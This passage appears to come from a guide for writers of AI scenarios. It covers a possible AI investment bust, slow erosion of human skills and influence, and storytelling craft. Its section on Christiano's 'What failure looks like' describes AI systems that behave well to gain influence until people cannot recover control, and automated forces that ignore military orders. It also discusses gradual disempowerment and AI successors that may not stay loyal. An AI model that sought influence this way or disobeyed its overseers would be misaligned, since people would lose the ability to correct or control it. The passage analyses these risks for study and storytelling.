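Revenue growth of 22% a year would let Anthropic cover the commitments but leave nothing for salaries or other expenses. To keep the commitments to half of revenue, it would need growth of 59% a year, or about 12% a quarter. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, so Anthropic has room to slow down, but growth had already fallen from 144% in the second. Price cuts and discounts explain only a little of that drop. They reduced revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52%.

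Quarterly figures can also hide a stall. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) estimated that the company's monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. The quarter still looked strong because most of the increase had come by July.

Anthropic might survive even if its revenue stayed flat. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised $81.3 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money and flat revenue would together pay the commitments to the end of 2030 and leave about $65 billion, or $15 billion a year, for all other costs. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a low-growth case, near the bottom tenth of what it thought possible. But the company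 would have to repay any credit it used, and the total for its commitments may be incomplete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside that total. If all $175 billion fell due by 2030, revenue would have to grow by 39% a year to match the payments, instead of 22%.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than its customers have promised to pay it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that Anthropic owes much of this spending even if its AI is little used. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut back with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, barely 1% of what it has promised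 to spend. It now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment.

OpenAI's recent revenue shows what a stall might look like. It was about $50 billion annualized at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). OpenAI, though, describes itself as "rapidly growing". Two months of flat revenue is not a bust, but a company with large fixed payments could not afford many years of it.

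### How a bust would spread

AI companies, chipmakers and data-center operators own shares in each other and buy from each other. Nvidia, for example, agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, which spends heavily on Nvidia's chips. Landymore (2026), in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*, quotes a review by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. A bust could travel through these links in five steps:

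1. Businesses cut their use of AI, or switch to cheaper models.
2. An AI company asks to pay less for data centers it no longer fills.
3. The operator of those data centers had borrowed against the promised payments, and it misses its own.
4. Lenders demand higher interest from every operator, including healthy ones.
5. Orders for chips fall, and so does the value of the chipmakers' shares in their customers.

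Something like the fourth step happened in October 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) describes how the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell despite its chief executive's assurances about future orders. 鲍's *股债双杀”的CoreWeave*, published on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that in one week the shares fell 25% and the yield on the bonds reached 15%. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years. Bonds from other data-center companies fell to record lows. Yet an analyst at Deutsche Bank recommended buying CoreWeave's shares, because demand for AI computing still exceeded supply.

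A realistic bust would probably be uneven at first, with some companies raising record sums while others could not borrow. On November 19, for example, Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading, even as worries about AI pushed American share indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) estimates that a moderate correction, in which AI shares fall and borrowing becomes harder, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points. The IMF now forecasts 3.1% growth for 2026, so a similar shock would leave about 2.7%, which is a bad year for many people but not a global recession. The IMF adds that losses would be larger if companies also cut real investment sharply and productivity fell short of expectations, with the worst effects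 in the United States and Asia.

By October 2026, the IMF counted an AI correction among three main threats to financial stability. It thought such shocks need not endanger the financial system by themselves but could if heavy borrowing amplified them, according to the Xinhua report *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026). It recommended limits on borrowing in AI and private credit. A writer can make a bust mild or severe by deciding how much of the losses falls on lenders. Shareholders' losses make them poorer, but losses at banks and insurers may also prevent businesses outside AI, such as builders and bakeries, from getting loans.

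### What survives a bust

British investors poured money into railway companies in the 1840s. Share prices peaked in 1845 and fell by about two thirds over the next five years, and companies never built roughly a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. But spending on construction peaked in 1847, two years after the shares, partly because companies could demand further payments that shareholders had promised. By 1850 Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway, nearly three times as much as in 1844. In an AI bust, data center construction might also continue long after share prices had crashed.

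American telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fiber. Internet traffic grew quickly, but capacity grew much faster, and most of the fiber lay unused. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books, and a Singaporean company later bought control for $250 million. An owner who had paid so little could sell capacity cheaply, and cheap capacity later helped online video spread.

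Fiber and railway track last for decades, but AI chips lose most of their value within five or six years, so the period of cheap computing after an AI bust might be short. Buildings and grid connections would last longer. Models do not wear out, so anyone who had downloaded one could keep using it.

The AI winters, two periods when funding for AI collapsed, were closer to a plateau and a bust at once. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had achieved far less than its supporters had promised, and Britain cut most of its support. In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. These methods had reached their limits. But a few researchers continued to work on neural networks, and by the late 1990s banks were using them to read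 handwritten checks. Today's AI descends from that work. A story about a winter should include someone like those researchers, working on an unfashionable idea with very little money.

An investment bust doesn't prove that the technology failed, though scenarios often treat it that way. A company with $68 billion in annual sales could still go bankrupt because it had promised to spend $117 billion. Its customers would still want the product, but it would have borrowed on bad terms or expected those customers too soon. Writers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat a record share sale as evidence that AI works well in hospitals.

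Many writers also end the story at the crash, before most of the interesting decisions are made. Someone still has to buy the data centers, decide who gets cheap computing power, and explain the losses to savers.

### A bust without a plateau, 2027 to 2036

In this fictional example, Meridian, an American AI company, has commitments like Anthropic's, but its revenue grows by only 15% a year. Its models keep improving, but most customers are content with last year's model, which costs a tenth as much.

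In March 2029, Meridian stops paying for three data centers it does not need. Their owner defaults on $12 billion of bonds, and two other operators default within weeks. An Ohio teachers' pension fund loses 4% of its assets. A county in Virginia, which had counted on taxes from a fourth data center, closes two libraries. Construction continues at sites that are nearly finished, so electricians do not lose their jobs until 2030.

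That year an electricity company buys the empty data centers for a fifth of their original cost and rents out the chips at a 70% discount. A small firm in Leeds uses them to train a model that writes hospital letters, which it could not have afforded to do before. Hospitals that had thought AI too expensive begin to use it for appointments. Meridian's creditors, who now own the company, close its safety team first and its sales team last. The company's next model arrives a year late, in 2031, and is clearly better than the one before.

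By 2033 the old chips are failing and rents are rising again. Lenders will finance new data centers only if customers sign five-year contracts. Large banks sign them, but schools cannot. Progress is slower than in the 2020s because computing power is growing slowly, and people still choose the direction of AI research.

In 2036, twice as many people use AI at work as before the crash. The teachers have slightly smaller pensions than they had expected, and the libraries in Virginia are still closed.

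## How to write harm that accumulates without a turning point

In slow erosion, people lose something a little at a time, and each small loss seems acceptable. It has no clear starting month, unlike the fictional bust above, where everyone could name the month it began. A writer has to decide what people are losing, how fast they are losing it, and why they let it happen.

### The arithmetic of slow loss

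Suppose an American state has 1,000 caseworkers who can decide a difficult disability claim without AI. At the end of 2027 it buys a system that drafts the decisions, and it starts to train fewer newcomers. Each year 5% of the experienced caseworkers leave and newcomers replace two fifths of them, so the number falls by 3%. After 20 years the state has 544 such caseworkers (1,000 × 0.97²⁰). No year looks worse than the one before, because the annual loss shrinks from 30 caseworkers in the first year to 17 in the twentieth.

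The rate matters a great deal over a long story:

| Yearly loss | Left after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 30% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

Most skills are harder to measure than the number of caseworkers. If the state instead tested how well its staff decide claims unaided, each year's result might typically be off by four percentage points. A difference between two tests would then have to be larger than about 11 points (2 × √2 × 4) to be distinguishable from test error. An official who compares each result with the first one will see a clear fall after about four years, but will never see one by comparing it only with the previous year's. People looking for slow harm can therefore miss it because they didn't keep the first measurement.

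### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early and influential account of AI harm without a turning point. Its first part starts from a difference between goals. A campaign can learn to persuade a man called Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting which ones work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because nobody can count that result. Christiano's argument continues in five steps:

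1. AI is very good at trial and error, so it quickly improves whatever people can measure, such as profits, reported crime or reported life satisfaction.
2. The measures drift away from what people wanted. For example, a police force might bring down complaints by suppressing them.
3. For a while, people notice this, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses.
4. The system grows too complex for people to correct unaided. They use AI to correct it, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure.
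5. Eventually, large attempts at reform meet resistance from millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal of its own.

Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In his scenario, people really get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether life is improving. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because AI might also make good measurement cheaper. A city could have an AI interview 10,000 residents about crime and compare their answers with hospital records, which would make it harder for the police to hide anything. A writer who uses Christiano's argument should explain why nobody does this, or why the police learn to get around it.

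In the second part of the essay, some AI systems come to seek influence, since behaving well is a good way to get it. They stay useful until people could no longer recover if many of the systems failed at once. Then, probably during a war or a natural disaster, one failure sets off another and people lose control for good. The preparation is gradual, but most of the harm comes at the end. Christiano also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. That refusal also happens on a particular day, so only about half of this second story is gradual.

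Christiano writes that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may get no warning of a large one. A writer can use this detail in either kind of story.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose influence even if every AI did what its owner asked. They start from the idea that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms depend on workers, governments on taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and beliefs spread only if people repeat them. AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence:

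- In the economy, AI does more of the work and makes more of the decisions, so workers have less to bargain with.
- A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to give citizens a say.
- AI produces more of what people read and watch, and may influence them in ways that make it harder to agree on a common demand.

Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Workers gain nothing by striking if nobody needs their labor. A government that can ignore workers may let AI companies write their own rules, and those companies may also run the media people would use to object. Kulveit and colleagues think that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process and that it could end in human extinction.

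David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's coauthors, gave the historical version of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because those states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He estimates a 70–80% chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100.

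### Objections and replies

Many critics point out that people would still own the AI. If AI companies make enormous profits, the money goes to shareholders, who can spend it as they like without working, as retired people live on their savings. Duvenaud replied to Wiblin with the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small share.

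The aristocracy resembles landlords more than shareholders, who would own part of the new industry. However, shareholders might not control what they own. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they are changing the world. Most people also own few shares or none, so some critics expect AI to concentrate power in a few human hands instead of taking it from everyone. Most of the public would lose influence in either case, and a writer can leave open whether the few at the top are really in charge.

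People would also keep their votes. Duvenaud answers that voters have never had a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons, and that competition with other countries would force any winning party to keep automating. He also expects governments to restrict protest once perhaps a third of adults have no job. Yet politicians already compete for the votes of retired people, who do little paid work. Retired people have this influence partly because most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A scenario in which votes stop mattering should show a popular policy that wins an election and then fails, and explain who or what blocked it.

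A third objection is that helpful AI would warn people, since anyone could ask an honest AI adviser where present trends are leading and what to do about them. But people often ignore good warnings when acting on them requires sacrifice, as they have with climate change. A chief executive who learns that the company is doing harm to keep up with its rivals can stop the company but not the rivals. Suppose an AI honestly tells its owner that it can build a more powerful successor with a 90% chance of staying loyal. An owner who fears falling behind might accept. After ten such upgrades, the chance that all ten successors stayed loyal is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

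The hardest objection to answer is that less influence need not mean a worse life. Most people today have almost no influence over their government or the economy, and many of them live well. Duvenaud accepts that people might enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. He expects the danger to come later, when people and machines compete for land or energy. If that competition never comes, the remaining harm is that people's comfort depends on the goodwill of others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that assessing any loss of influence involves judging which kinds of influence matter. A writer has to make that judgment openly, because some readers will see no harm in a comfortable life without influence.

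Petr Jedlička has a different complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, as does the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose model comes next, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects some people to organise against AI, others to organise against them, and countries to adopt AI at different speeds. Expectations could matter as much as events. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose their influence might likewise revolt before they have lost much. Opposition often fails, so the decline might still continue, but a story with no opposition is hard to believe for the same reason as one in which institutions never respond.

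### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause extinction or a permanent collapse. A *decisive* risk is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligence taking over. An *accumulative* risk is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a "triggering event" causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Citizens resist government surveillance, and governments respond by increasing it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

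Kasirzadeh answers the objection that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse, because most economies recovered within a few years.

An accumulative catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh defines it, still needs a trigger, so her model explains why a society becomes fragile but doesn't describe a catastrophe without a turning point. Writers of slow erosion can still use her zigzag curve, in which society partly recovers from each disruption but becomes more fragile overall. A story with some good years is more believable than one in which everything declines together.

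### Attempts to measure the loss

In 2026 researchers began trying to measure whether AI is reducing people's control over their lives. In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

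Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but that could still mean tens of thousands of cases in every hundred million. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent the texts unchanged. A few regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret, which suggests that they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

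Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of conversations that users had rated. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not know why. Different users may have sent ratings, or people may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse while its customers grow happier, much as Christiano feared.

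The study covers one company's product and single conversations, so it can't show whether society as a whole is losing control. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly warns against relying on AI usage figures, since a programmer whose AI writes all the code may have more control over the result than before. A better test is to slip bad decisions in among those a human supervisor has to approve, and count how many the supervisor catches. One reply to that post adds that the test misses a common failure, in which supervisors spot the error but keep quiet because they fear legal liability.

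Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring who can decide things together. They call a group "decisive" if it can settle a matter when its members agree. On a planning board with five human members, for example, any three can win a vote, and there are ten possible groups of three. If an AI takes one seat, only four of the ten groups are entirely human. With two AIs there is one, and with three there are none. The first AI holds only a fifth of the votes but removes six of the ten all-human majorities.

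AI can also gain power without a seat on the board. If it picks which four of 40 applications the board discusses, all ten groups are still human, but the board has lost much of its choice. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. It works well in fiction because the meetings look exactly as they did before.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies a similar idea to one person with an AI adviser. Its index is what the person could have achieved with no adviser minus what they can now expect to achieve, both judged by their original goals. A good adviser can lower the index. The model covers people who keep their goals but lose the power to pursue them alone, and leaves out those whose goals the adviser has changed. The two groups would make very different characters, since the first would probably feel trapped and the second quite content.

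None of this work yet provides a yearly figure that a writer could use in a scenario. Duvenaud mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track the loss over time. Until someone publishes one, the rate of decline in a story is a guess, and the writer should say so.

### How a slow loss becomes permanent

A capacity that has fallen to 54% may still recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. A writer therefore has to explain why people can't rebuild what they lost.

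The caseworker example shows how this can happen. Suppose that with a determined effort the state could train newcomers equal to 10% of its experienced staff each year. With 5% leaving, the number would grow by 5% a year. Getting back to 1,000 would take about six years if the effort began at the end of 2037, with 737 caseworkers left, and ten years if it began at the end of 2043, with 614 left.

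Suppose the only training college needs at least 600 experienced caseworkers to supply its teachers and supervise its students. The number falls below 600 during 2044, and the college closes, so nobody replaces the 5% who leave each year. The state loses 30 caseworkers in 2045, more than the 18 it lost the year before but no more than it lost in 2028. To a manager it looks like an ordinary year, but the state can no longer rebuild its staff on its own.

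The closing of the college is a threshold, but it did not cause the decline, so the story still has no turning point. If a legislator had kept the college open for another year, it would have closed the year after, because the number of caseworkers was still falling.

People may also be unable to go back because they depend on the new system, or because the system can stop them. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to prevent a return. Dependence suits more scenarios because it doesn't require AI that resists its owners and works even with perfectly obedient AI.

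Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations regularly check whether they could restore human decision-making. In the example, this would mean switching the AI off for a week each year and seeing how many claims the caseworkers could decide. A scenario writer can use this drill to show the decline, or have a new director cancel it to save money.

### Two stories

Titotal's *Slopworld 2035* ends in nuclear war, but its beginning is more useful here. A company called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of the architects with a chatbot. A developer uses the chatbot to design an apartment building. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, nobody has planned a boiler room, and black mould grows on the walls. The developer still makes a larger profit than usual because the design was cheap. The tenants suffer but have nowhere else to go because of a housing shortage.

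This explains well why nobody stops the harm. The person who chooses the AI doesn't live with the result, and the architects who object look as if they are only protecting their jobs. Titotal took some of the details from life. A translation agency had begun paying titotal's girlfriend a lower rate to "proofread" machine translations, although correcting them took nearly as long as translating from scratch. If enough agencies do this, fewer people will train as translators, even if no agency fires any.

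The later chapters are less convincing. Vastum's allies lay off 90% of air traffic controllers, planes crash and blackouts spread, but the public accepts one excuse after another. Titotal admits a backlash would probably come before things got this bad, and says the story needed a small elite controlling politics and the media to prevent it. Harms like mouldy apartments can continue without such an elite because they never make the national news. The story's AI is also much weaker than the AI of late 2026, but the story's mechanism still works wherever buyers cannot judge quality and someone else bears the consequences.

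*A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025), by the blogger L Rudolf L, assumes that AI becomes extremely capable and does what people tell it. Around 2028, most well-run organisations stop hiring technical staff. In the early 2030s, people still choose the strategy of firms and governments, but they leave more of the thinking to AI every year. By the end, anyone can give orders to an AI, but with millions of competing orders, no one controls the overall direction, and whatever spreads fastest shapes the future.

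Ordinary people survive in this story mostly because of how their rulers see themselves. American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders as heirs to a civilisation. China's Communist Party promises that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese. In a discussion of the story, Rudolf compared this to Britain in the 1700s, where opposition to slavery owed much to Britons' idea of themselves as a free people. The public may be as safe in 2040 as it was in 2025, but its safety now depends on its rulers' self-image instead of its own bargaining power, a loss that can't be traced to any one date.

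One reader asked why people would need to understand their world if loyal AIs could look after their interests. The story has no complete answer. It would be stronger if it included something that most people wanted, asked their AIs for, and did not get.

### Removing the final event

These stories suggest a simple test for slow erosion. Take away the final event and ask whether serious harm remains.

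| Story | Final event | What remains without it | Does the harm still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, first part | None | People are richer but cannot steer society | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | A cascade of failures | People depend on AI that still serves them | Mostly not |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | None needed | People have little influence over the economy, culture or the state | Yes |
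| Kasirzadeh's 2040 | A cyberattack on three continents | Mass unemployment, surveillance and extreme inequality | Yes, but it is no longer an existential catastrophe |
| *Slopworld 2035* | Nuclear war | Bad housing, blackouts and too few experts | Yes |
| *A History of the Future* | None | People are safe only while their rulers wish it | Yes, for readers who value control as well as comfort |

*Slopworld 2035* would lose little except its ending and become an intermediate future. A story that fails the test may still be good, but it is really about the event, and a policy designed to prevent it might be enough.

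The writer should then repeat the test with each of the other large events. If removing a single election or court ruling from the middle would save everyone, the story still has a turning point.

### A procedure for the writer

The scenario should name what is gradually being lost. This should be something people could count or test, such as how many caseworkers can decide a claim without help. "Trust" and "autonomy" are too vague unless the author says who can no longer do what.

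**The story should say what causes the decline and how fast it happens.** In the example, the state trains too few newcomers. The author should work out the figures for every date in the story and consider whether the decline would level off. Titotal notes that the internet made travel agents unnecessary, yet about half of the jobs survived, and their number has barely changed since 2008.

**The scenario should explain why nobody stops the harm.** Usually each step helps someone who matters, and the harm falls on someone else or comes later. In the example, the wait for a decision drops from seven months to three weeks, and claimants are delighted. The scenario should also include some resistance and at least one partial correction. In 2033 a newspaper reports that the AI has refused hundreds of people with rare diseases, so the state requires a caseworker to review every refusal, but the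 caseworkers have eight minutes for each file and agree with the AI 99% of the time.

The writer also has to decide how someone in the scenario could notice the harm. For example, in 2037 an auditor slips 50 faulty refusals into the files, and the caseworkers catch 19, down from 41 in 2028. The auditor's report is public, but the agency's own figures show faster decisions and fewer complaints, and the legislature prefers those figures.

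**A scenario can show the harm without a disaster.** In 2047 voters elect a legislature that has promised to make benefits easier to get. It changes the law, but approvals hardly rise. The remaining caseworkers can't tell whether the AI is misapplying the new rules or whether the new rules were badly written. Claimants who should qualify go without benefits, and the legislature passes a second law that works no better.

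The author can also use the same figures to write a better outcome. If one legislator takes the auditor's report seriously in 2037, the state can begin training again while it still has 737 people who can teach. It would be back to 1,000 caseworkers by early 2044, after six years of paying for staff it did not appear to need.

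## How to make an undramatic future worth reading

The most dramatic event in the caseworkers' twenty-year decline is an auditor's report that the legislature ignores. A story like that may be plausible, but few people would finish it, and an official who stops reading halfway learns little.

### Why these futures are hard to tell

Intermediate futures are hard to turn into stories. Their causes are spread out, so no scene contains them all, and no one person decides what happens. They have no clear ending, because each correction leaves another problem to correct. Their results are also mixed, which makes it hard to draw a simple moral. In the caseworker story, claimants get faster decisions, but the state loses its experts.

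The literary scholar Rob Nixon described similar difficulties in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). Slow violence is his name for harm that happens "gradually and out of sight", such as the damage from toxic waste, deforestation or mines left behind after a war. Burning towers and tsunamis hold an audience, but slow disasters "star nobody", and many of their casualties come years or generations later. Politicians also have little electoral reason to act on slow disasters, because they can promise voters a tax rebate by next August but get no credit for preventing a poisoning thirty years from now.

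Much of this is true of AI. In the earlier hospital scenario, nobody counts the school leavers who never become medical secretaries. But Nixon writes about harm, and readers who can see a poisoning usually know what to think of it. The same AI may eliminate one person's job and detect another person's cancer. Nixon's victims are also mostly poor people who live far from those who profit, while many people who use AI can see what it does to their own work. A writer on AI may therefore find it easier to show the changes than to say whether they are good or bad overall.

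The novelist Amitav Ghosh had almost the opposite problem. In an extract from *The Great Derangement* (2016) published by Scroll.in, he recalls that a tornado struck a road he hardly took, just after he had walked down it. He tried for years to put the tornado in a novel and failed each time, because he would have dismissed it as a contrivance in anyone else's book. Ghosh argues that realist novels depend on unlikely events, such as chance meetings, but hide them under everyday detail. He thinks freak weather is too unlikely to hide, so serious novelists leave it to fantasy, horror and science fiction.

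Ghosh writes about novelists who leave out catastrophe. Although the best-known writers on AI instead leave out the ordinary years, his argument is still a useful warning to anyone writing about those years. Geologists were once so sure that the Earth changed gradually that they derided the theory of continental drift for decades. A writer who keeps a calm tone can likewise come to believe that nothing sudden will happen, which is the same mistake as choosing the most likely event every month.

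Ghosh also complains, according to The Wire's *Why We Do Not Hear the Waters*, that the Western novel became fixated on individuals. This complaint applies to both subjects. For example, a story about one caseworker can't easily show what is happening to a thousand caseworkers.

### A rule against improbable technology

Science fiction writers have argued about how ordinary a future should be. The novelist Geoff Ryman wrote the 2004 Mundane Manifesto after the 2002 Clarion writing workshop. In Futurismic's *Geoff Ryman on the origins of Mundane SF*, he recalls some writers there complaining that old ideas were driving out new ones. The manifesto's supporters promised stories without interstellar travel, aliens or alternative universes, according to extracts in the entry *Geoff Ryman* in an online dictionary of science fiction. They could still use robotics, virtual reality, enhanced genomes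 and nanotechnology. Strahan quotes Ryman explaining that "mundane" means "of the world", and that the young writers wanted to keep to the most likely future, including good futures that were likely.

The novelist Rudy Rucker objected strongly in *On Mundane SF* (2007). He thought science fiction should shock people into noticing how odd the world is, and that responsible writing about important issues can be "timid and boring". He also pointed out how much science changes, suggesting that a mundane writer in the year 1000 would have allowed only stories about alchemy, the black plague and the papacy. He worried that an imaginary "plausibility censor" would inhibit him.

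Julian Todd replied in the comments with a story about a museum in Bangkok, where every statue seemed to be of the Buddha in one of three postures. Todd wished that the king had made artists carve something else for one week a year. Todd wrote that science fiction looks just as repetitive to an outsider, because its characters keep escaping the future that scientists expect. Few stories show big events that nobody can escape. Rucker called this the most cogent defence he had seen. He still preferred to write escapist books, but he agreed that other writers might do well to try such stories, if they came up with something surprising and "not just more bad news."

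Ryman told Locus in 2011 that mundane science fiction is about "total social change", and he didn't think its rules led to small stories. He said television science fiction disappoints because it adds spaceships without rethinking the society around them.

Rucker was right that a list of banned technologies dates quickly. Another commenter on his post put AI beside aliens and faster-than-light travel as things the Mundanes thought very unlikely. A writer who followed them would have missed the main technology of the 2020s. A better rule for AI scenarios is to allow any capability if the author says when it arrives, who makes it and what it costs. Under that rule, a robot that takes biopsies can appear in 2034 at a price some hospitals can't afford, but it can't be introduced without explanation at the end to clear the queue.

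### Ordinary people and old equipment

In *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* (1986), the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin explains why stories favor exciting activities over dull ones. Prehistoric people in warm regions got most of their food by gathering plants, but it is hard to tell a gripping story about picking one wild oat after another. The mammoth hunters did have a gripping story to tell. Their story also had a hero, and everyone else soon became a minor character in it.

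Le Guin objects to the idea that a story should fly like a spear towards its target and consist mainly of conflict. She suggests that a novel is more like a bag, which holds things in relation to one another. Some of those things may be in conflict, but the purpose of the whole is "neither resolution nor stasis but continuing process." Her argument fits the politics Lindblom describes, in which nobody is in charge and each correction leads to another.

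In the hospital scenario, the bag might hold a pharmacist who enjoys her new authority, a man waiting for his tablets, the insurance clerk who drafted the rule, and a school leaver looking for a secretary's job. They never meet, but the signature that the insurer requires for each change of dose connects the first three. The school leaver is included because the hospital has stopped hiring. A bag can hold anything, so each life should show a cause or an effect that the others don't. If two characters lose their jobs to the same software, the writer can cut one.

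The designer Nick Foster made a similar proposal to people who invent products for the future. In Core77's *The Future Mundane* (2013), he blames designers for borrowing the look of science fiction films without needing the plots that go with it. He recommends three changes:

- Design for the people whom films treat as extras, such as the man at the bus stop, because most customers will never save the world.
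- Put new things among old ones. A new screwdriver will probably go into a toolbox with tools from an earlier generation.
- Let things partly fail. A typical failure will be a call with no sound rather than a rocket hitting the planet.

One of his examples is the cereal box in the film *Minority Report*, whose singing cartoon won't stop until the hero throws it across the room. A reader commented that the scene would have been more realistic, and more dystopian, if the hero had ignored the noise. A good test for AI scenarios, then, is whether characters who have lived with a technology for ten years have stopped being amazed or annoyed by it every day.

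Foster answers the objection that big events do happen by saying that even during wars and famines there will still be breakfast, work and the common cold. He is right, but this means that ordinary detail is not evidence of an ordinary future. People in the race ending of *AI 2027* also eat breakfast for about two years before the AI kills them. Foster's techniques make an undramatic future easier to believe in, but the writer still has to explain why it stays undramatic.

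Foster returned to this theme in a 2015 talk, also called *The Future Mundane*, where he said the future will include garbage, staplers and milk as well as spacecraft. Propela's *Nick Foster in The New York Times* announced both an article on why the future will feel ordinary and his 2025 book, *Could Should Might Don't*, about how people think about the future.

### Caring for something over many years

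Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is probably the best model for a long AI story without a disaster. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains "digients", digital creatures that the company Blue Gamma sells as talking pets. Like children, they learn from years of attention. Ana eventually takes responsibility for one digient, Jax.

Most of the trouble comes from business decisions. Just before the launch, a digient swears, so a manager restores all the digients from copies saved three days earlier. They forget everything since then, including the first time they rolled down a hill. Blue Gamma sells the digients cheaply and makes its money from their virtual food. When the digients grow demanding, owners get tired of them and switch them off, and the company's income falls. Years later, the digients' virtual world is obsolete, and moving them to a new one costs more than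 their few remaining owners can pay.

The reader worries throughout, even though no villain causes any of this, because Ana wants something definite and each ordinary event threatens it. A fall in food sales matters because it might mean the end of Jax. The same method would work for the caseworkers. A reader who has spent four chapters with a woman trying to train her replacement will care when the college closes.

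Wolfe, reviewing the book in 2010, noted that Chiang moves between short scenes and a reporter's voice that can sound like a corporate timeline. This lets Chiang cover a year of slowing sales in one sentence, then show one afternoon at a playground where a regular playmate is missing. Chiang also includes posts from the owners' online forum, where people share tricks, complain and ignore good advice. The posts show the range of owners without making each of them a character.

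Near the end, another owner pays for the move by agreeing to let a company that makes sexual companions copy and alter his digient. Ana is horrified, but the deal gives Jax a future. She briefly imagines the life he might have, stops herself, and tells him it is time to do his homework. The ending settles whether the move will happen and leaves the rest open.

In Chiang's story, Ana believes that there is no shortcut to the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world. Companies have since built AI that can do much skilled work without anyone raising it, so the story's technology has aged less well than its method. A writer can still borrow its pattern of long care and small threats without assuming that AI has to be raised.

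### Invented documents

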